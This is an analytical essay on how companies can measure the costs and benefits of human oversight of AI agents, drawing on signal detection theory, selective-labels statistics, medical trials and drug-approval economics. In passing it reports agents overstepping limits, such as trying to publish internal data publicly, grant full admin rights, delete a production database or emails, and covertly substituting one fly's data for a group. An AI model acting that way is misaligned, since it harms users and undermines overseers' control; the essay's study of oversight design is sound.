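# Counting the Costs of Too Much Human Oversight of AI Agents

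## Human oversight of AI agents and the costs it leaves uncounted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending payments, rather than only answering questions. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and handle customer requests, and they often have a person check what the agent does, which is called human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" an automated system's behaviour.

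Oversight prevents damage, but it also delays or blocks some useful actions and discourages people from trying others. People notice when an approved action does damage, but hardly anyone notices these losses. A company that wants to set its oversight sensibly has to measure both.

### What agents do and how people check them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans the next step. The surrounding software carries out that step with whatever tools the agent has (a command line, a browser, a payments system) and returns the result to the model, which then plans the following step. The loop lets an agent handle tasks that nobody has written out in advance. For the same reason, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the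 agent's possible sequences of actions and test them beforehand.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples of what can go wrong, drawn from the company's internal use of its own coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both attempts.

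An oversight policy specifies which of an agent's actions a person must check, and whether they do so before the action, during the work or afterwards.

Approval takes place before the agent acts. The agent stops at an approval prompt, which holds one action until a person allows or refuses it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts these pauses in the software around the agent, so that they do not depend on the agent's restraint. The software intercepts the action, shows the reviewer what the agent proposes and why it matters, and resumes according to the answer. Approval gives the firmest protection against irreversible actions, provided the prompt comes first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a prompt that comes after such an action as "notification rather than control".

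In monitoring, a person follows the log of actions while the agent works and can pause or stop the agent. This does not delay the agent, but the person has to keep up with it and needs some signal to tell a bad action from a merely unusual one, a difficulty that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises.

An audit takes place after the agent has finished its work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an agent in a computational biology laboratory that had to summarise how fast a group of fruit flies moved. The final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team discovered only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. An audit can find that sort of error, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, and it takes considerable effort. Passi and Singh also describe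 five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

Most of the costs below are greatest for approval, because it is the form of oversight that makes the agent wait. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, a short run for an agent that can work for hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends matching the form of oversight to how risky and reversible each action is.

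### Misses and false alarms

A check can miss a harmful action and let it through, or it can raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless action or sending it to a person. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives an example of both. A driverless train's detection system might miss a person on the track, or it might mistake an object for a person and make the train brake unnecessarily, which may cause only a delay.

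When a false alarm flags an AI agent's harmless action, a person usually reviews the action and allows it, and the company loses a little time and attention. Sometimes the person refuses it, and the company loses whatever the action would have achieved. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, classes such a refusal as an error, though it can look prudent. Where no written rule is broken, the paper counts holding or cancelling an action as a false alarm and treats asking the person whose decision it is as the right response.

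The number of harmful actions a company misses depends on two rates. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops. The number of misses is the number of proposed actions × the base rate × (1 − the catch rate).

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or simply by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates the two. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, the reviewer's ability to tell them apart is

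$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Take a reviewer who refuses 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones (rates chosen only for illustration), which gives a *d′* of about 2.5. A manager now demands a catch rate of 90%. If the reviewer's *d′* stays the same, *F* has to rise to about 11.4%. Suppose there are 100,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. The reviewer stops one more harmful action and refuses about 6,400 more harmless ones.

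That might still be a good trade if the harmful action was bad enough and the harmless ones were worth little, but companies rarely know how much the harmless ones were worth. A harmful action that gets through has a victim, a date and someone to blame. Reid and colleagues mention two cases that became public, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database and the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a director at Meta. They note that the general databases of AI incidents record only harms that are already public. Failures that companies discover internally mostly stay out of these databases. A useful action that was refused is even less likely to be recorded, because it leaves no outcome to inspect, and the reviewer who refused it may never learn that it was harmless.

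Fear of blame also encourages reviewers to refuse too often. Passi and Singh warn that the people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. A reviewer in that position has a reason to refuse whenever in doubt, because they will be blamed for a bad approval while other people bear the consequences of a needless refusal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion", and managers similarly strengthen the reviewer's habit if they look only at incidents.

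### The costs to count

The full bill for oversight has five parts: reviewers' time, waiting, work never tried, worn-out attention, and movement to unmonitored tools.

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to measure because companies already know what they pay for an hour of it, but wages understate that cost. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that review spent in one place is unavailable elsewhere, so a programmer who keeps re-checking reliable code has less capacity to check fragile code. Systems that look alike can also need quite different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

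Human review delays work by more than the minutes the review takes. A reviewer may need ten seconds to approve a payment but take two hours to get to it, and everything that depends on the payment waits too. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents run for hours or several run in parallel. Better software can reduce how much work is held up. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the agent carry on with whatever does not depend on the held action, partly because a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to cut back on oversight.

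Work never tried is the hardest of the five to see. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual workaround is to restrict the agent to narrow, procedural tasks, which rules out other uses. Some of those refusals were surely right, but a project that stops at this stage produces no log or complaint, and outsiders cannot tell a sensible refusal from a wasteful one. For agents already in use, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can undermine the main reason for having them, which is that they work on their own.

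Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate. Each false alarm, meaning a prompt about a harmless action, makes the reviewer a little less likely to catch a harmful one. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, which may be a sign of approval fatigue, although most of those actions were probably harmless anyway.

Finally, people go around their employer's checks by using unmonitored AI tools or settings, a practice often known as shadow AI. Anthropic says fatigue with permission prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic sells an automated alternative to those prompts, so it has an interest in the story, but the incentive is easy to believe. Work done outside the checks still carries its risks, and the company loses its chance to stop harmful actions.

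### What drug approval and defensive medicine contribute

Two older fields have struggled with costs of this kind. One studies drug lag, the delay between a drug becoming available in one country and being approved in a stricter one. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, describes how critics in the 1960s and 1970s complained that the press publicised drug accidents such as thalidomide, while the victims of delay were largely anonymous. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves, compared with harm from withholding drugs, and that fear of blame makes this worse. They express the imbalance as a weight. A regulator who counts a death caused by a drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death from lack of one would reject a drug that saves 14 patients in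 100 and kills 10.

Economists have estimated such losses since the 1970s, and *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) re-examines one of the earliest estimates using newer data. This research offers methods for estimating the cost of delay that can be applied to AI agents, as well as some mistakes to learn from.

The other field studies defensive medicine. *Patient safety assurance in the age of defensive medicine* gives the US Office of Technology Assessment's definition, which is that doctors order tests, procedures or visits, or avoid high-risk patients or procedures, primarily to reduce their exposure to malpractice liability. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians* divides the behaviour into assurance (ordering extra tests) and avoidance (avoiding certain patients and procedures). Their counterparts in the oversight of AI agents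 are needless approval prompts and projects that nobody will sign off. This literature helps identify defensive checks, which are made to protect the checker from blame and have little or no effect on the outcome.

### When oversight is too strict

An oversight policy is too strict once one more check costs more than the harm it prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out the condition for a single item, in its case a field that software has read from a financial document. The field is correct with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and an error remains after review with probability *r*. Accepting the field unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore the better choice only if

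$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

The condition becomes simpler for an agent's action. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful and *h* the reviewer's catch rate. A harmful action then gets past review with probability *p*(1 − *h*), and the check is worth making only if

$$c < p \times h \times L$$

In words, the check must cost less than the damage multiplied by the chance that the action is harmful and the chance that the reviewer catches it. The cost *c* has to cover all five items above, which is difficult because waiting and fatigue depend on how many other checks there are. The hundredth prompt of the day does not cost the same as the first.

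Under this definition, a company can have too little oversight as well as too much. If the next check would cost less than the harm it prevents, the company should add it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, shows how the value of review depends on the cost of a miss. Its system passed uncertain cases to a reviewer. When a miss cost 5 units, the system's average cost was 0.275, slightly higher than the 0.268 of full automation. The system cost 19.2% less than automation when a miss cost 10 units, and 78.4% less when a miss cost 100. The results also depended on the reviewer's accuracy. The system's accuracy was 0.927 without review, 0.913 with a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 0.936 with one who was right 95% of the time.

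An oversight policy that wastes money on routine file edits might be far too lax for changes to a payments system. Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with automated checks by default, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### An invented company

An invented company makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its figures are round numbers that describe no real firm.

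| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Work available for agents | 100,000 actions' worth a month |
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000, or 10 harmful actions a month |
| Damage from a harmful action, if the agent carries it out | $20,000 |

The invented company compares three oversight policies.

| Policy | Actions that a person must approve each month | Harmless actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 0 |
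| Approve everything | 100,000 | 99,990 |
| Approve only the riskiest 5% | 5,000 | 4,990 or more |

With no approval, the expected damage is 10 × $20,000, or $200,000 a month. Spread over 100,000 actions, that is $2 an action. So if a person must approve every action, the average check can be worth at most $2, even if the reviewer misses nothing. That $2 has to cover the reviewer's time, the waiting and everything else on the list.

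Under the third policy, a check can be worth much more, but only if the company can tell which actions are risky. If all ten harmful actions fall among the 5,000 that a person reviews, the base rate in that group is 1 in 500, and each check is worth up to $40. If the company's ranking is no better than chance, the group contains one harmful action every two months on average. A check is then worth $2 at most, as before, and nearly all the damage still happens.

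Later sections add the remaining inputs, including how long a review takes, what share of problems reviewers catch, and how much work moves to unmonitored tools.

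## Finding a fair comparison: what would happen with less oversight

Every cost of oversight is a difference between the results of two policies. If a company says that approval prompts add 200 hours a month, it means 200 hours more than under some other policy, and the number depends on which policy that is. So the company has to specify the alternative before it measures the cost.

Requiring approval for every action at the invented company adds 100,000 prompts a month compared with requiring none, and 95,000 compared with requiring it only for the riskiest 5%. The choice of comparison affects the benefit much more. A perfect reviewer who checks everything prevents $200,000 of damage a month compared with having no approval. Compared with checking only the riskiest 5%, the same reviewer prevents no extra damage if all ten harmful actions fall within that 5%, but an extra $190,000 on average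 if the company's risk ranking is no better than chance.

The comparison also has to describe both policies as people actually follow them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a company's employees have similar habits, dropping its rule that a person must approve each command would give up less protection and save less time than if they read every command carefully.

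### The missing-outcome problem

When a reviewer refuses an agent's action, nobody learns whether it would have been useful, pointless or disastrous. Statisticians call this missing-outcome problem "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) lists some familiar cases. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them.

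The refused actions were probably riskier than the approved ones, because reviewers had reasons for refusing them. The company wants to know how much riskier, and it can't find out by studying the approved actions and assuming that the refused ones were similar, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution. Adjusting for the risks in the log may not help. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that decision-makers, such as judges ruling on bail, also act on information missing from the data. For example, a reviewer who knows that a database migration is under way might refuse a command that looks identical, in the log, to a hundred approved ones.

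A company's existing records are much more useful for judging a stricter policy than a laxer one. To judge a stricter policy, the company can pick out the approved actions that the new rule would have stopped and count how many did damage. To judge a laxer policy, it needs the outcomes of refused actions, which it doesn't have. People reviewing incidents with these records will therefore tend to find arguments for more oversight and hardly any for less.

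*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the problem arose at the payments company Stripe. A model scored each payment for fraud, and Stripe blocked those that scored above a threshold. A year later, engineers trained a replacement in the same way on newer data, and it did much worse. The replacement needed to learn from the outcomes of payments like those the first model had blocked, but blocked payments had no outcomes to observe. Fraudsters also adapt over time, but Manapat did not think that explained so large a drop.

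### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

The company can test many refused software actions by running them in a copy of the system. A copy of the database will show whether a command would have deleted customer records, and a copy of the code will show whether an edit would have passed the tests. This works badly for actions that depend on other people, since a copy can't show how a customer would have answered an email. A harmful action can also look harmless if the copy lacks the real system's data or access rights.

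Stripe let through a small random share of the payments its model would have blocked. Manapat gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the model would block 100,000 payments out of a million. Stripe releases 5% of them, or 5,000, and finds that 4,000 are fraudulent and 1,000 are legitimate. Each released payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are legitimate. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold and go through, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%. Without the random release, Stripe would have no way to count the 20,000 false alarms.

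The release rate need not be the same for every action. If the company releases action *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, it can estimate the number of harmless actions that its policy would refuse as

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over the released actions that turned out to be harmless. Manapat recommends releasing more of the borderline cases and very few of the obvious frauds, within a fixed budget for deliberate losses (his example is $10,000 a month). The rates should not fall too steeply, however. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's estimates jumped whenever one of these entered or left the 90-day window.

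A company that uses AI agents should release only low-risk, reversible actions, which limits its estimate to those. It should also release whole tasks rather than single actions, because the method, as Manapat warns, needs independent events. A fraudster's ten attempts on the same card count as one event. Agents retry too, so the outcome of one released command may depend on what the agent tried before it. Anthropic says that when its automated check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

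Reviewers may not go along with the experiment. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender whose senior managers suspected that branch staff were turning down too many applicants. Loan officers sorted the applicants they had rejected into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The officers had financial reasons to be cautious, and they approved only 53% of the applications the computer had selected.

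The experiment covered 787 applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, although some measures of stress were worse. The extra loans also seem to have made money for the lender, though much less than its usual ones. So both the applicants and the lender had been losing something when officers refused these loans, and nobody could have learned this from the lender's ordinary books.

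Karlan and Zinman compared all the applicants the computer had picked with all those it had not, whether or not the officer approved them. That matters because the officers probably approved the better applicants among those picked. A company should likewise compare actions by the group it assigned them to, not by whether the reviewer followed the instruction. If only 53% of the chosen actions go ahead, the difference between the groups will be roughly half the effect of letting an action go ahead.

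If a company cannot release anything at random, it can still learn something from differences between reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case refused by one person might have been allowed by another. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 actions at random, and one refuses 100 while the other refuses 40. If the lenient reviewer's 60 extra approvals lead to one more harmful action, about 1 in 60 of the strict reviewer's extra refusals was justified. The method fails if the company sends its difficult cases to its strictest reviewer, as many companies would.

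### Why adopters make a poor comparison group

The easiest comparison is between people who already have less oversight and people who have more. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, among its business customers, users of its automated checks "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for merging). It did not say how it calculated this figure. At the time, users or their administrators had to choose the automated checks, so the figure compares people who chose them with people who did not.

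Self-selection alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose that heavy users of AI agents submit 20 pull requests a month and light users submit 10, whether or not they adopt the automated checks. If half of the adopters are heavy users, but only a fifth of the non-adopters are, adopters average 15 pull requests and non-adopters average 12, a difference of 25%.

The adopters Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic sound like heavy users. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had started building his own version of the automated checks before Anthropic's came out, and often runs three or four sessions at once. An engineer at Gusto had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. People like these would probably submit more code than their colleagues under any oversight policy.

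The automated checks probably have some effect, because Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The 25% figure might be too low, since the non-adopters include people who skip the checks and so never wait for approval. But the number of pull requests would also rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces. The true effect could be zero, 25%, or more, so a company should not use the figure in a budget.

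### Random assignment, and what happens when people avoid it

Random assignment deals with self-selection because chance determines who gets which policy. It is the best design when a company is undecided between two policies and can run both at once.

The company can randomise single actions, which quickly gives a large sample. This works for narrow questions, such as how long an action waits for approval, but gives misleading results for anything that builds up over a day. If half of the actions skip review, the reviewer has half as many prompts and may read them more carefully, so the reviewed half looks better than it would if every action needed approval. Randomising whole teams avoids this because each team works under one policy. But a company has far fewer teams than actions, so one unusually productive team can skew the result.

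People can also avoid the policy they dislike. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it repeated an earlier experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. From August 2025, 57 developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased this avoidance.

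Developers from the earlier experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. A trial of approval prompts could be biased in the same way. If engineers know that a task may be randomly assigned to strict approval, they could postpone their long agent tasks or do them with unmonitored tools, and the trial would then understate how much the prompts slow engineers down.

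Assigning developers instead of tasks would stop them from picking tasks, but METR notes that it would also worsen the problem of who joins and make the estimates less precise. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay. A company, unlike METR, can assign the policy after someone has started a task and cannot easily withdraw it.

### A prescribing alert that an ethics board stopped

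The closest medical parallel to an approval prompt is a computer alert that blocks a prescription. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of one such alert, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

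The new alert blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could bypass it by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia option only seven times.

The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals and was due to last seven months. For the control group, they identified the orders that would have set off the alert, so they could compare the same kind of order in both groups. They counted it as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

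Clinicians ordered one of the two drugs 8,826 times. The alert appeared 194 times in the alert group and would have appeared 148 times in the control group. The success rate was 57% with the alert and 13.5% without it. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

The alert clearly succeeded in changing prescribing, but the researchers' monthly checks for treatment delays found four patients whose care had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board still stopped the trial early. Before the trial, the board had questioned whether it was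 ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

At the control group's success rate, the 194 alerts would have led to about 26 successes. They led to 111, or 85 more, with one delayed or missed treatment for every 21 extra successes. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many cases of bleeding the extra successes prevented, which the trial did not establish. Strom and Schinnar say somebody would have to go through the records of the patients who received both drugs to find out. The researchers also looked only for delays that were likely or definitely due to the alert, so there is no matching figure for the control group, where a pharmacist's phone call might have delayed treatment too.

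Companies that require approval prompts rarely look for delays. The hospital researchers found delays because they decided beforehand which ones to look for and then read patients' records every month.

### Halving the human readings in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a better model than the alert trial for a company that wants to loosen its oversight, because it removed human checks, while the alert trial added a check. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial replaced part of this double reading with AI.

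The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists were told to read each scan unaided before turning these marks on.

Each woman was randomly assigned to a group only after the radiographer had taken her scan, so nobody could hold back a case the way METR's developers held back tasks. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The researchers counted every woman in her assigned group, including 342 whose scans the AI failed to process because of software faults.

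*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are the closest available measure of cancers that screening missed, although some will have developed after the scan. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

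| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening caught more cancers. The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the researchers designed the trial to rule out a rise of 20% or more, not to show a drop. They had decided in advance that ruling out such a rise would make AI support acceptable, and they calculated that this would take 100,000 women. The upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% rise, is just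 inside that margin.

A company that wants to cut back on review can use what statisticians call a non-inferiority trial. It decides beforehand how much extra harm it would accept in return for the savings, then tests whether it can rule out a larger increase. If it sets this margin after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the results meet.

The MASAI trial removed the second radiologist's reading from most scans and also gave the remaining radiologist help from AI. No group had only one of these changes, so the trial does not show that the second radiologist was unnecessary. A company that drops its human approvals and adds an automated check at the same time will also have difficulty separating the effects of the two changes. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a £10 million trial of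 AI-assisted screening involving nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### When a company cannot randomise

Staggered introduction is the next best design. It suits a company that has already decided to change the policy for everyone but can still draw lots for the order in which teams switch. The teams still waiting show what would have happened anyway. Suppose the first teams to switch go from 40 finished tasks a week to 46, while the waiting teams go from 40 to 44 because a better model came out that month. The estimated effect of the new policy is then two extra tasks a week, not six. The design misleads if the order is not random, or if the waiting teams start to behave as though they had already switched. The comparison also ends when the last team switches, which may be too soon to see whether the effect fades, as it did with the prescribing alert.

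Anthropic introduced its automated checks in stages, based on customers' plans. They became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but remained optional on its Enterprise plan. A comparison between the stages would therefore mix the effect of the checks with the effects of every other difference between large companies and smaller customers.

A natural experiment is a change in rules or circumstances, not made by researchers, that creates comparable treated and untreated groups. A company should watch for these when it cannot run a trial. The approval system might break down for a day in one office but not in another, or a new regulation might cover one subsidiary but not the others. Researchers have used much larger natural experiments, such as the rule that kept some US military patients from suing their doctors and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT.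 The comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time. If the approval system broke down because the network failed, the network failure will also have affected the office's work in ways unrelated to oversight.

A before-and-after comparison needs only a date and some records. It is good enough for large, immediate effects, such as the average wait for approval falling from two hours to five minutes. It is weak for slower effects, because AI models improve within months and people get better at using them. It is particularly misleading after an incident. The invented company averages ten harmful actions a month with no approval, but if they occur independently, about one month in twenty will have 16 or more. If managers react to such a month by adding approval prompts that catch nothing, the next month will probably have about ten harmful actions, and the prompts will seem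 to have cut the number by more than a third.

Surveys are the weakest way to measure how much is lost to oversight. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. Employees who dislike approval prompts could misjudge just as badly how much time the prompts take. But surveys can reveal losses that logs don't record. METR found out about the withheld tasks by asking, and a company that wants to know what its staff have stopped attempting will also have to ask them.

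### How many clean actions are enough

A company that relaxes its checks will want to know whether harm has stayed rare. Suppose it lets *n* actions go ahead without review and none of them does any harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

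$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 harmless actions, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 actions if all are harmless. If one is harmful, the company needs about 47,000 actions in total to rule out the same rate.

The invented company's agents take 30,000 actions in about nine days. If the true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect three of them, at a total cost of $60,000, and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. It would do better to start with a group of actions that it has good reason to think are much safer. If the rate in that group is 1 in 100,000, the expected damage over 30,000 actions is $6,000, and the chance of no harmful actions is 74%.

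The number of clean actions needed also depends on the damage, *L*, from each harmful action. From a clean run of *n* actions, the company can infer that the expected damage is at most about 3*L*/*n* per action. If *L* is $20,000, a clean run of 30,000 actions gives a limit of $2 per action. If a check costs only 50 cents, the company needs 120,000 clean actions to show that the check is not worth making.

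Comparing the harm under two policies takes far more data. A company needs about 470,000 actions under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one policy halves a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 actions. That is more than nine months of the invented company's work. An ordinary company's trial can measure waiting times and refusals within weeks because they are common, but it will usually be too small to give a good estimate of the harm that oversight prevents.

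The formula assumes independent actions, but agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If the 30,000 actions came from 1,000 sessions, and a session that goes wrong usually goes wrong throughout, the company has 1,000 independent observations and can rule out only a rate above 3 in 1,000 sessions. It also has to wait long enough for harm to be discovered before it counts an action as harmless. Stripe allowed 60 days for cardholders to dispute a payment. And when the company changes the model behind its agents, its earlier record is no longer good evidence about the new model.

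### What to log from the first day

A company cannot reconstruct most of this information later, so it should start logging before it changes any policy. Stripe recorded each payment's risk score, the probability of releasing the payment, the decision under its normal rule, and the actual decision. The same fields work for AI agents, with some additions.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every proposed action in full, including refused ones | To run refused actions later in a copy of the system |
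| The task and session it belongs to | To count independent events |
| The model, and the oversight policy in force | To separate a change of policy from a change of model |
| The risk score, and what each policy under consideration would have decided | To find the actions on which the policies differ |
| The group that chance assigned, and the probability of release | To weight released actions and compare groups as assigned |
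| The reviewer, the decision and the reason given | To compare strict reviewers with lenient ones |
| When the prompt appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when they answered | To separate waiting from reviewing |
| What the agent or user did after a refusal | To see whether they retried, found another way or gave up |
| Any harm, its cost and the date someone discovered it | To decide how long to wait before calling an action clean |
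| Tasks that people withdrew or moved elsewhere | To detect people avoiding the policy they dislike |

The agent's software can fill in most of these fields automatically. The main exception is withdrawn tasks, which the company will have to ask people about often enough that they still remember them.

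## Putting a price on delay: what studies of drug approval found

Economists began to estimate the harm done by cautious drug approval in the early 1970s, after a US law made it much harder to bring new drugs to market. Some counted drugs that arrived late or never, and others counted deaths or dollars. Most concluded that caution did more harm than good. But one of the most careful estimates, which had shown a gain from faster approval, showed a loss after a later researcher recounted the deaths from a single drug.

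### The law that started the argument

In 1961 doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken the tranquilliser thalidomide. The drug harmed some 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved it. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. The law had required manufacturers since 1938 to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the amendments also required them to prove that it worked. By 1976, according to Gieringer, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

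Thalidomide was weaker evidence for longer reviews than it seemed. The FDA was still reviewing the drug when news broke that it caused birth defects, and the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, sees no reason to think the agency would otherwise have refused it. Gieringer, whose study Cato also published, notes that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the defects. The delay protected Americans mainly because other countries had used the drug first. If those countries had been equally cautious, Americans might have been the ones to discover the harm.

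### Drugs that arrived late

The simplest way to measure drug lag is to compare when two countries got the same drugs. Britain was a good comparison for the United States because it had similar medical standards and a large drug industry of its own. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, Wardell reported an update to March 1979 that covered nine areas of medicine. The ratio was still three or four to one, and of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first as had reached the United States first.

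*The drug lag*, a study of 1977 to 1987, found that the gap had lasted. Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. The average lag was 1.9 years, and it was no shorter at the end of the period than at the beginning. It ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. According to Wardell, the United States was the 106th country to approve co-trimoxazole. This is the antibiotic that the prescribing alert in the Pennsylvania trial blocked for patients on warfarin.

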